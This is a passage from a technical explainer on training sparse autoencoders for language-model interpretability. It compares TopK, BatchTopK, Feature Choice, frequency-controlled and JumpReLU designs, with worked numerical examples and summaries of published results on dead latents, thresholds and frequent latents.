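TopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a limit on the number of active latents, built into the encoder. On each input, the encoder keeps the k latents with the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a researcher who wants an L0 of 32 sets k to 32. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced the rule in 2013, and Gao and colleagues scaled it up to GPT-4 in 2024. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch, so the number can vary from input to input.

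### How TopK selects latents and trains them

The encoder first computes a value for each latent, called its pre-activation, and then keeps only the largest ones:

$$p_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The decoder is the same as in a ReLU SAE, and the main loss is the squared reconstruction error. With k = 2 and pre-activations of 9, 7, 5 and 1, the SAE keeps the 9 and the 7 unchanged, because no penalty shrinks them. The formula has no encoder bias, and leaving it out made no difference to the final error in Gao and colleagues' tests.

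Ranking latents by activation only makes sense if the activations share a scale. A latent with activation 5 and a decoder direction of length 2 adds as much to the reconstruction as one with activation 10 and a direction of length 1. SAEs usually give all decoder directions the same fixed length, which puts the activations on a common scale. The SAEs in *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection for Llama 3.1 8B, instead account for decoder length when ranking latents.

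Gradient descent can't reduce L0 directly, but here it doesn't have to, because k never changes. It only has to improve the latents that TopK selects. For a decoder direction $v_i$, the slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_i} = \begin{cases} -2\, v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) & \text{if latent } i \text{ is selected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i} = -2\, z_i\, (x - \hat{x}).$$

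Both slopes are zero for an unselected latent, so the input changes neither its encoder direction nor its decoder direction. In a ReLU SAE with the same pre-activations, the latent at 5 would be active and this input would update its weights, but under TopK with k = 2 it does not. If a latent misses the top k on every input, the reconstruction loss never changes its weights, and it can become active again only if changes elsewhere in the SAE bring it into the top k. JumpReLU latents can get stuck below their thresholds in a similar way, but *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the problem as especially stark under TopK.

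### Reviving dead latents

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. Besides initializing the encoder to match the decoder, they added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead latents on whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

Here $e$ is the error left by the live latents, and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of that error from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. A latent counts as dead after about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) without activating. The weight α is typically 1/32, and the extra term adds about 10% to the computation.

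Suppose the live latents leave an error of (0, 1), and a dead latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a pre-activation of 0.3. Its contribution is (0.18, 0.24), which lowers the squared error in the auxiliary term from 1 to 0.61. Raising the pre-activation to 0.8 would lower it to 0.36, and turning the direction towards (0, 1) would lower it further. The gradient pushes the latent towards both changes. If the pre-activation grows enough to enter the top k on some input, the latent is live again and is trained by the main loss.

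In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), standard SAEs trained without the auxiliary loss had 54–69% dead latents on Gemma 2 2B and 61–83% on Qwen3-8B, depending on the layer. With the auxiliary loss, about 0% were dead, although the main runs with it also used a larger dictionary. Dead latents are not an argument for TopK over L1, however, because Gao and colleagues' L1 baselines, which used other countermeasures, had no more of them than their TopK SAEs.

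AuxK can also fail if the auxiliary path includes a ReLU, because a dead latent with a negative pre-activation then contributes zero and again gets no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes a fix that lets a small part of the negative value through on this path only. In a synthetic check, this gave a gradient to latents that had received none under the ReLU.

Dead latents are harder to revive when k is small. In SAEs for a weather-forecasting model, *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that dead latents took much longer to recover at lower k, and that in some of the sparsest SAEs part of the dictionary never recovered. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15 on synthetic data, even with the auxiliary loss. Those latents still fired occasionally, but rarely enough to be counted as dead, which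 suggests that training had settled on a poor solution.

### The gains over ReLU SAEs

In 2024 the main evidence for TopK was its sparsity–reconstruction curve. With 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ReLU SAEs at the same L0, and about the same error as Gated SAEs. The advantage over ReLU SAEs grew with dictionary size. When the reconstruction replaced the original activation inside GPT-2 Small, TopK improved the model's predictions more than it improved squared error.

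Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar gain in a June 2024 update on Transformer Circuits. Its TopK and Gated SAEs did about equally well, and clearly better than its standard SAEs, even though the team had spent less effort optimising the two newer designs and had not yet added a counterpart to AuxK. So the reconstruction gain does not seem to depend on OpenAI's particular setup.

### Overfitting to k

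Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with one k and tested them with others to see whether the number of active latents could be chosen after training. Reconstruction error fell as the test k increased until slightly past the training value, then rose substantially. The language model's loss was less affected. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k.

This happens because latents outside the top k get no gradient from the reconstruction error. In the example with pre-activations of 9, 7, 5 and 1, training with k = 2 leaves the 5 out of the reconstruction, so the error on that input doesn't adjust the 5 toward the right amount to add. If the first two latents already reconstruct the input perfectly, adding the third at 5 raises the squared error from 0 to 25.

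Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction loss with a larger k:

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

Training an SAE with k = 32 to also reconstruct with 128 latents was enough to make its error fall steadily across all tested values of k, but it slightly raised the error at k = 32.

*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) averages the reconstruction loss over every number of latents from 1 to K. A single HierarchicalTopK SAE, trained on Gemma 2 2B with K = 128, matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately with K = 32, 64 and 128. Averaging over only every eighth number of latents worked just as well.

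They also found that TopK SAEs trained with k = 128 did worse at lower values of k than SAEs trained for those values. When the researchers reduced k after training, many latents became almost dead, firing less than once in 100,000 tokens. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that the error falls steadily up to the training k, because the error at a smaller k can still be higher than that of an SAE trained for that k. In automated interpretability scoring, the HierarchicalTopK SAE scored almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas the ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored lower at 128. The test covered one language model and involved no human raters.

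### Sharing the limit across a batch

TopK activates the same number of latents on every input, regardless of the input's complexity. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and wrote that the constraint should ideally apply to the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) takes roughly this approach. For a batch of n inputs, BatchTopK pools all the pre-activations, keeps the n × k largest, and sets the rest to zero. The auxiliary loss stays the same.

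With three inputs and k = 2, both rules keep six values:

| Pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 7, 5, 1) | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 5 |
| (4, 3, 1, 0) | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| (8, 2, 1, 0) | 8, 2 | 8 |

BatchTopK drops the 2 on the third input to keep the 5 on the first. If the decoder directions are at right angles to each other and the pre-activations are the true strengths, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values, which is 28 for TopK and 7 for BatchTopK.

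When directions overlap, the largest values aren't necessarily the most useful ones. A latent that carries something important may also lose its place to another because its values are naturally smaller. In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) call this an "activation lottery". Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, scores each latent over the batch, keeps a pool of high-scoring latents, and applies BatchTopK within that pool.

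On Pythia-160M, some Sampled-SAEs with small pools did better than BatchTopK at k-sparse probing, while BatchTopK had the lowest reconstruction error. On synthetic data designed to produce the lottery, however, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance. Sampled-SAEs did substantially worse, which Oozeer and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

The paper's explanation for the gains is also doubtful. According to the paper, one of its scores, the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activations, favours a latent that activates at 10 on half the inputs over one that activates at 100 on 5% of them. Over 100 inputs, those latents score about 71 and 224, so the rare, strong latent scores higher. The probing gains may be real, but this score does not filter out rare spikes in the way the paper describes.

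*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) extends pooling beyond the batch to the layers of a language model. It applies this method to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input, and adapts the auxiliary loss to match.

### Replacing the batch with a threshold

Under BatchTopK, an input's active latents depend on the other inputs in the batch. If the third input in the table were (8, 6, 6, 0), the six largest values would be 9, 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5, and the second input would lose both of its active latents even though its own values had not changed. This dependence is tolerable in training, where batches mix thousands of tokens from different texts, but it is a poor basis for interpreting a single sentence, whose tokens resemble each other.

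After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch with a fixed threshold θ. They record the smallest positive activation that survives in each of many batches and take the average:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\left[\min\{z_{i,j} : z_{i,j} > 0\}\right]$$

Every latent then uses θ as its cut-off. The smallest surviving value in the table is 3. If the smallest surviving value in a second batch were 4, θ would be 3.5, and the second input in the table would keep only its latent at 4. The number of active latents for an input can therefore change, but with batches of thousands of inputs, the cut-off should vary much less between batches than in this example. In *BatchTopK: A Simple Improvement for TopK-SAEs*, a July 2024 post, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that using the threshold slightly improved results, probably because each batch's own cut-off is a noisy version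 of the same number.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) still uses this recipe. It describes SAEs with k = 32, the usual AuxK settings and an averaged threshold, and its six thresholds range from 0.741 to 0.787.

After the conversion fixes θ, the average number of active latents can still differ from k. If new inputs have generally stronger pre-activations than the texts used to estimate θ, more latents will pass the threshold. Even on the original data, averaging the batch minimums doesn't guarantee an average of exactly k. *Llama Scope* and Balagansky and colleagues avoid this second problem by choosing the threshold that gives the desired average count.

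Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a single cut-off can also let some latents fire too often and others too rarely in the same SAE. During training, no gradient can adjust the cut-off for each latent, whereas JumpReLU learns its thresholds using gradients. To count reliably which latents fire together, *MetaSAEs* (2026) used a separate threshold for each latent after training, set so that the latent fired about as often as it had under BatchTopK.

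Results are mixed when an SAE is trained with one activation rule and run with another. In the July 2024 post, TopK-trained SAEs performed poorly with BatchTopK, and so did BatchTopK-trained SAEs with TopK. Balagansky and colleagues found almost no harm on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 64. Switching a TopK SAE to a fixed threshold lowered its explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511. For a BatchTopK SAE, explained variance was only 0.0013 higher with the threshold than with exactly 64 latents on every input.

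These findings are hard to reconcile because a threshold and BatchTopK should select nearly the same latents on a large batch. The earlier post reported one set of experiments on GPT-2 Small and warned that its results might be a fluke. If the Gemma figures are typical, letting the number of active latents vary by input matters less after training than the argument for BatchTopK suggests.

### BatchTopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

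Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on a billion tokens of web text, with k set to 16, 32 and 64. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 16,384. At k = 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and degraded next-token predictions less. It also did better than TopK at k = 16 and k = 64.

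BatchTopK's results against JumpReLU were more mixed. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and did less damage to the model's predictions at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower reconstruction error at all three levels, but it did less damage to predictions only at k = 16, while JumpReLU did less at 32 and 64. JumpReLU's better result came on the larger and newer model, and on the measure closer to what the language model actually uses. However, the L0 values matched only approximately, because Bussmann and colleagues had to adjust JumpReLU's L0 through the penalty strength, using three strengths for each model.

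The number of active latents in BatchTopK SAEs did vary between inputs. One SAE activated a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the low counts came from the marker at the start of each text, which carries almost no information. TopK would activate k latents on that marker every time. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability directly, but they expected BatchTopK's to be similar to TopK's because the designs are so alike.

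### Limiting how often each latent fires

Neither TopK nor BatchTopK limits how often a particular latent fires, so one latent could be active on nearly every input while another is never active. *Jumping Ahead* reports that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have more latents active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. It is debatable whether this is a fault. Oozeer and colleagues count such latents as a benefit, citing work that found some of them track meaningful things such as position in the text.

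Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the TopK rule to each latent instead of each input. In a Feature Choice SAE, each latent is active on a set number of inputs in the batch, the ones where its pre-activation is largest. With the same three inputs and budgets of 3, 1, 1 and 1 for the four latents, the first latent keeps 9, 4 and 8, and the others keep 7, 5 and 1. There are still six active values, but now every latent is active on at least one input and has a gradient. On this batch, the third and fourth latents were inactive under TopK, and the fourth was inactive under BatchTopK. On the earlier assumptions, the squared error is 15, compared with 28 for TopK and 7 for BatchTopK, so keeping every latent active increases the error relative to BatchTopK.

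The budgets have to be unequal because some concepts are much more common than others. In SAEs released by Gao and colleagues, Ayonrinde found that latent frequencies closely followed a Zipf-like curve, similar to the one for word frequencies. The budget for the latent of rank i is therefore

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

with α around 1 and β around 6.8 for GPT-2 Small. At those values the most common latent gets about 14 times as many inputs as the hundredth. Equal budgets did clearly worse, with loss recovered more than 10% lower.

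Training starts with Mutual Choice, which is essentially BatchTopK, and a version of AuxK that also trains latents that fire much less often than the curve predicts. Feature Choice is an optional final stage. On GPT-2 Small, both designs recovered more of the loss than TopK at the same sparsity.

Ayonrinde reports no dead latents in Feature Choice SAEs, even with 16 million and 34 million latents, but the experimental setup describes dictionaries of only 4 to 32 times the activation width, or up to about 25,000 latents. The rule makes latents fire whether or not they are useful, so the absence of dead latents is weak evidence of their quality. The rule also needs very large batches. With 16 million latents and an average of 32 active per input, a batch must contain at least 500,000 inputs for every latent to be active once. Processing a single text after training again requires a threshold,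 which no longer guarantees the budgets.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, control frequency through the encoder bias. Their method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies, by default ten groups with targets from 10% of inputs down to 0.1%. Gradient descent trains everything except the biases. Every 50 steps, a separate rule checks the fraction of recent inputs on which each latent fired, $\hat{p}$, against its group's target $p$:

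$$b \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(b - \gamma_- r,\; -1) & \text{if } \hat{p} > p \\ \min(b + \gamma_+ \bar{r},\; 0) & \text{if } \hat{p} < 10^{-6} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is the latent's largest recent pre-activation, $\bar{r}$ is the average of those maximums over the live latents in its group, and the two γ values are small step sizes. A latent becomes harder to activate if it fires too often and easier to activate if it almost never fires. Between the two limits the bias does not change, so the target works as a ceiling. The floor of −1 lets a few latents for very common features exceed the target.

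Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B with about 66,000 latents. The method's reconstruction error was close to TopK's at the same average L0 and lower than that of L1 SAEs. A single group with one target did worse than ten groups. They also prove that a simplified one-group version recovers the true features when the data follow their statistical model, but the proof doesn't cover the grouped version or real activations.

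They call the method nearly tuning-free because results changed little once there were at least ten groups and the highest target was high enough. But the method doesn't set L0, because the targets are only ceilings on how often each latent fires. If every latent fired exactly at its default target, about 1,600 would be active on an average input. The actual number is lower and depends on training, so a researcher who needs an L0 of 50 would have to find suitable targets by trial and error, much as with λ.

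## Learning a threshold for each latent with JumpReLU

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, whereas a trained BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all of them. The JumpReLU sparsity penalty counts active latents regardless of how strongly they activate, so it works like hard thresholding and doesn't shrink the latents that stay on. But the gradient of this count is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Most of the design is meant to solve this problem.

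### The activation and its loss

A JumpReLU latent compares its pre-activation $p_i$ with a positive threshold $\theta_i$:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Erichson, Yao and Mahoney named JumpReLU in 2019, in work on defending networks against adversarial attacks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied it to SAEs in July 2024 in *Jumping Ahead*.

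Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 2 when its feature is present and sometimes 0.3 when the feature is absent, because other features overlap with its direction. A plain ReLU lets both values through. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 removes the false activation but also reduces the 2 to 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 sets the 0.3 to 0 and leaves the 2 unchanged, because the threshold changes only the cut-off.

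The loss adds a charge of λ for every active latent:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(p_i - \theta_i)$$

Here $H$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one, so the sum is the L0 of that input. In DeepMind's method, the penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder learn only to reconstruct the input, much as in TopK, where k sets the sparsity.

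### How a threshold gets a gradient

If a latent has a threshold of 0.4 and a pre-activation of 2, raising the threshold to 0.41 changes nothing. The same is true of almost every input, so the slope for any single input is zero. Across a large set of inputs, however, a few pre-activations lie between 0.40 and 0.41, and the change switches those latents off. The average loss therefore does respond to the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* derives its slope:

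$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Bigl( \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, 2\theta_i\, v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; p_i = \theta_i \bigr] - \lambda \Bigr)\, \rho_i(\theta_i)$$

The expectation is the extra squared error from switching off a latent that sits exactly at its threshold, and λ is the resulting reduction in the sparsity penalty. The factor $\rho_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. If λ is larger than the extra error, the slope is negative and gradient descent raises the threshold.

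Hardly any input lands exactly on the threshold, so training uses the inputs in a narrow band of width ε around it:

1. The SAE processes a batch of N inputs with its real thresholds.
2. For each latent, the training code finds the inputs whose pre-activation is within ε/2 of the threshold.
3. For each of those inputs it computes $2\theta_i\, v_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) - \lambda$.
4. It adds up the results, divides by Nε, and treats the answer as the slope.

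This is a straight-through estimator, a general method for training a network that contains a step function. The network computes its output with the real step and uses a substitute slope only when updating the weights. Here, the substitute gives a standard statistical estimate of the true slope of the average loss.

Suppose a latent has a decoder direction of length 1 and a pre-activation equal to the true strength, with λ = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, and two inputs in a batch of 100 fall within the band. If the threshold is 0.4 and the two strengths are 0.38 and 0.42, the latent is off for the first input, which leaves an error of 0.38 and contributes 2 × 0.4 × 0.38 − 0.25 = 0.054. The latent is on for the second input, which leaves no error and contributes −0.25. The contributions add up to −0.196, and dividing by 10 (the batch size times ε) gives a slope of about −0.02, so the threshold rises.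 If the threshold is 0.6 and the strengths are 0.58 and 0.62, the slope is about +0.02, so the threshold falls.

The threshold θ settles near 0.5, or √λ, where the squared error that the latent removes (θ²) equals its L0 penalty (λ). This is the hard-thresholding cut-off from the one-latent case, now learned by gradient descent.

With many latents the best threshold can differ from one to the next, even though λ is the same for all. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is θ, but the other latents leave only *c*θ to explain along its direction. Switching it on then lowers the squared error by (2*c* − 1)θ², and the break-even threshold becomes

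$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2c - 1}}.$$

With λ at 0.25, a latent that overestimates what is missing (*c* = 0.75) needs a threshold of 0.71, while one that underestimates it (*c* = 1.5) needs a threshold of 0.35. If *c* is 0.5 or less, switching the latent on never lowers the loss.

The band width is a compromise, because a very narrow band contains few inputs and gives a noisy slope, while a wide one includes inputs too far from the threshold to be informative. DeepMind's team chose 0.001 after scaling the activations to a mean squared length of 1. The shape of the band matters little, since smoother weightings gave similar results to a plain cut-off. The team's SAEs had few dead latents, even without an auxiliary loss or resampling.

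### DeepMind's method and Anthropic's

Anthropic's interpretability team published a different recipe in the January 2025 *Circuits Updates* (Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the JumpReLU activation and the estimator but changes most of the rest.

| | DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each latent | λ if active | λ × tanh(4 × activation × decoder length) |
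| What the penalty trains | Thresholds | Thresholds, encoder and decoder |
| Band width ε | 0.001 | 2 |
| Scale of an activation with n numbers | Mean squared length 1 | Mean length √n |
| Period over which λ rises | First 10,000 steps | The whole run |
| Extra loss for inactive latents | None | A small penalty |

The two band widths are on different scales. Each Gemma 2 2B activation has 2,304 numbers, so Anthropic's scaling gives them an average length of 48, the square root of 2,304. Anthropic's band of 2 therefore equals about 0.042 on DeepMind's scale, roughly 40 times the width of DeepMind's band.

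The tanh function rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off at 1. For a decoder direction of length 1, the penalty is 0.04λ at an activation of 0.01, 0.38λ at 0.1, 0.96λ at 0.5, and practically λ at 3. Doubling an activation of 0.01 therefore doubles its penalty, as under L1, but doubling an activation of 3 adds practically nothing, as under L0. Similarly, three duplicate latents at 0.01 receive about the same total penalty as one latent at 0.03, but three at 2 receive three times the penalty of one at 6.

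The penalty levels off as activations grow, so it causes almost no shrinkage. Conerly and colleagues use a λ of around 10. Activating a single latent then lowers the total loss only if its activation exceeds √10, or about 3.2, where the penalty is nearly flat and barely reduces the activation.

The other main change is that Conerly and colleagues let the penalty's gradient reach every parameter. Under DeepMind's method, if an active latent improves reconstruction too little to justify its penalty, the penalty can switch it off only by raising its threshold. With Conerly and colleagues' change, the encoder can also learn to give that latent a lower pre-activation. The penalty's gradient on the encoder comes mostly from weakly active latents. At an activation of 0.5, the gradient is 7% of its value at zero, and at 1 it is about 0.1%.

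The extra loss keeps latents from dying. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write it in *Sparse but Wrong*, where they follow Anthropic's recipe, it is

$$\lambda_P \sum_i \max(0,\; \theta_i - p_i)\, \lVert v_i \rVert_2.$$

A latent with a threshold of 1.1 and a pre-activation of −0.4 is 1.5 short of firing, and this term nudges it upwards on every input, even though the pre-activation is negative. The nudge is tiny, because $\lambda_P$ is only 0.000003, but an inactive latent receives it on almost every input. (Conerly and colleagues print the latent's output where this formula has $p_i$. Taken literally, that would give the encoder of an inactive latent no gradient at all.)

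Anthropic's SAEs also begin training far from sparse, with starting biases that make roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input. The weight on the sparsity penalty, λ, then rises gradually from zero until the end of the run. Conerly and colleagues found the extra loss very helpful against dead latents, but they did not test most of the other choices separately. They ask readers to treat the note like remarks at a lab meeting, and it does not compare their method with DeepMind's.

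### How the two behave in training

At least one researcher who has used both DeepMind's and Anthropic's versions found a large practical difference. DeepMind's version needed about two billion training tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 barely fell and raising λ seemed to have no effect, so the run looked broken. It never worked on toy data. Anthropic's version behaved more like an L1 SAE. L0 responded to λ, training took far fewer tokens, and it also worked on toy models.

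DeepMind's settings may be one reason for the slow start. Thresholds begin at 0.001, and training adjusts their logarithms at a learning rate of 0.00007. The Adam optimiser moves a parameter by about the learning rate per step if every step is in the same direction. A threshold would then take about 56,000 steps, or 230 million tokens at DeepMind's batch size, to rise from 0.001 to 0.05. The narrow band makes the slope noisy, which would slow the rise further, and only the thresholds respond to the penalty in the meantime.

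This would not have affected DeepMind's experiments, which trained the SAEs on eight billion tokens, until they had converged, but it could affect other comparisons. Bussmann and colleagues trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on one billion tokens each, before Anthropic published its recipe. If JumpReLU SAEs typically need two billion tokens, some of theirs may not have finished training, and BatchTopK's lead on GPT-2 Small would be less impressive than it looks.

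The JumpReLU SAEs whose L0 settled near the true value on toy data also followed Anthropic's recipe, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit for the plateau. Their inputs were built from 50 orthogonal features, the most common present in 34.5% of inputs and the rarest in 5%. A gap between absent and clearly present features probably explains the plateau in L1 SAEs, and it would also explain this one. With JumpReLU, though, changing λ within the plateau doesn't change the activation strengths that remain above the threshold, but L1 SAEs seem to find the plateau more reliably.

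### Aiming at a chosen L0

People often say that TopK sets L0 directly while JumpReLU can only approach it by trying values of λ. That is true of the standard loss, but the original paper already contains a way round it. An appendix to *Jumping Ahead* replaces the penalty with

$$\lambda \left( \frac{\text{L0}}{\text{L0}_{\text{target}}} - 1 \right)^2.$$

With a target of 50 and λ at 1, the penalty is 1 at an L0 of 100, 0.04 at an L0 of 60, and 0.25 at an L0 of 25, so the penalty also rises when too few latents are active. The same estimator supplies the gradient. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained this way ended with an L0 close to their targets, and their sparsity–reconstruction curve was similar to the one from the ordinary penalty.

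The method works because the penalty's slope acts as a λ that adjusts itself. One more active latent costs about

$$\frac{2\lambda}{\text{L0}_{\text{target}}} \left( \frac{\text{L0}}{\text{L0}_{\text{target}}} - 1 \right).$$

At an L0 of 51.25, the marginal penalty for activating another latent is 0.001, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.03 in the one-latent case. Below 50, the marginal penalty is negative, so activating more latents reduces the total penalty. L0 should therefore settle slightly above the target of 50. The feedback controller for L1 SAEs also steers L0 toward a target, but it has to change the amount of shrinkage to do so.

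A target can apply to each input or only to the average. Suppose the target is 50 and two inputs have 20 and 80 active latents. The penalty above, applied to each input, charges 0.36 for both, so it pushes towards equal counts, as TopK does. A penalty on the average charges nothing, which is closer to BatchTopK. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, use the average. Their SAEs replace the usual activation with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, and they start from an existing SAE whose L0 they want to keep:

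$$\left( \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{L0}]}{\rho \times \text{L0}_{\text{original}}} - 1 \right)^2$$

The factor ρ starts at 1 or 1.02. If the trained SAE's L0 differs from the original by more than 1%, they adjust ρ and train again, up to three times. Most of their SAEs ended within 1% of the original L0. The few others differed by up to about 5%, and all of them had a lower L0 than the original.

Yin and colleagues also show that a smooth approximation of L0 can overcount active latents during training. For SAEs that began as JumpReLU or TopK models, their initial version partly counted many inactive latents. It estimated L0 at 190 to 209 when the real value was 160, which made the SAE too sparse early in training. They fixed this by measuring how far each pre-activation was from the cut-off instead. They also tried an L1 penalty, but at any strength it only moved the SAE along its original sparsity–reconstruction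 curve.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK when many latents are active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a billion tokens each and L0 values from about 10 to the thousands. They scored each SAE with k-sparse probing, using 16 latents per concept and a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. At low L0, the two designs did about equally badly. Both improved as L0 rose to around 200 or a little higher. Beyond that, JumpReLU's score fell much less than BatchTopK's. The scores were all roughly between 0.78 and 0.84 on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, so the gap was a few hundredths.

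Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the separate thresholds are responsible. Their evidence that a single cut-off cannot suit every latent comes from BatchTopK SAEs, where they measured how strongly ordinary inputs point along each decoder direction. If a direction mixes several features, many unrelated inputs will partly align with it, positively or negatively, and the distribution of these values will be wide. The distribution was wide at an L0 of 10 or 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 the centre was narrower still, but a separate hump of very high values had appeared. They interpret this as some latents becoming cleaner while others mixed features more.

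The learned parameters partly fit this account. The spread of JumpReLU's thresholds grew with L0, as would be expected if latents needed increasingly different cut-offs. BatchTopK, which has no separate thresholds, relied more on its encoder biases, and these varied more from latent to latent. A bias can partly replace a threshold. If the shared cut-off is 3 and a latent should fire only above 5, a bias of −2 achieves that, but it also reduces a pre-activation of 8 to 6. Less intuitively, JumpReLU's average threshold also rose with L0, although a higher threshold on its own makes a latent fire less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the thresholds may have been compensating for the encoder biases, which rose too.

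These results don't isolate the thresholds as the cause. The JumpReLU SAEs also had the tanh penalty, with gradients from it to every parameter, a different learning rate and a different way of reviving dead latents. Training a JumpReLU SAE with one shared threshold, and everything else unchanged, would be a much better test. The advantage also appears mostly at L0 values above the best ones for probing. This means JumpReLU is less harmed by an L0 target that is too high, but it is little evidence about which design is better when L0 is well chosen.

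### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Very frequent latents, which fire on at least 10% of tokens, are more common in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs than in Gated ones, but there are still few of them. In the least sparse SAEs that *Jumping Ahead* examined, they made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 of about 131,000 latents, and they nearly disappeared in the sparsest SAEs. Even so, 80 such latents would add at least 8 to the average L0, which is a noticeable share when L0 is below 100. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many of these latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. With a looser cutoff of 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs can have considerably more frequent latents than JumpReLU SAEs.

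Frequent latents probably arise because an L0 penalty ignores activation strength, so it penalizes strong, common latents relatively less than L1 does. Suppose one latent is active at strength 10 on half of all inputs and another at strength 1 on 5% of them. L1 penalizes the frequent latent 100 times as much as the rare one, while L0 penalizes it only 10 times as much. Anthropic's June 2024 update on Transformer Circuits fits this explanation, since it describes frequent latents as a common outcome of methods that reduce shrinkage, including an earlier version of the tanh penalty. It found them pathological at high L0, but not at the lower L0 values that these methods make practical.

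*Jumping Ahead* also found the frequent latents less interpretable than others, although they became easier to interpret in sparser SAEs. It is unsettled whether this is a fault in the SAE or a property of the language model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a workshop paper, reports that most of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together. An SAE would need such a pair to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's activation cannot fall below zero. If the quantity is present on most tokens, both latents will fire often. The paper also found that the frequent latents span the same space in SAEs trained from different random starting points, but that the individual latents differ. So the space appears to reflect something real in the network, while the SAE's choice of axes within it is somewhat arbitrary,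 which could be why the individual latents are hard to interpret.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind described a JumpReLU penalty they used to try to remove frequent latents. A latent's frequency is the share of inputs in a batch on which it is active, so the straight-through estimator can supply a gradient for it, just as it does for L0. The same update tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used in training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, and the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

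To single out frequently active latents, a penalty has to grow faster than their frequency. A penalty proportional to frequency would not do this, because average L0 is the sum of all the latents' frequencies. One latent active on half of all inputs adds 0.5 to L0, and so do 50 latents active on 1% each. Squaring the frequencies, for example, gives a penalty of 0.25 for the one frequent latent and 0.005 in total for the 50 rare ones.

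One objection in the discussion of the update's section *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* was that the fix is ad hoc. The reply was that this matters little for a training procedure if the evaluation measures what people care about, though frequent latents do need more research. Evaluation is difficult because, if the opposite pairs track real quantities, suppressing them could make an SAE look tidier while it splits those quantities among rarer latents or leaves them out of the reconstruction.

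### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

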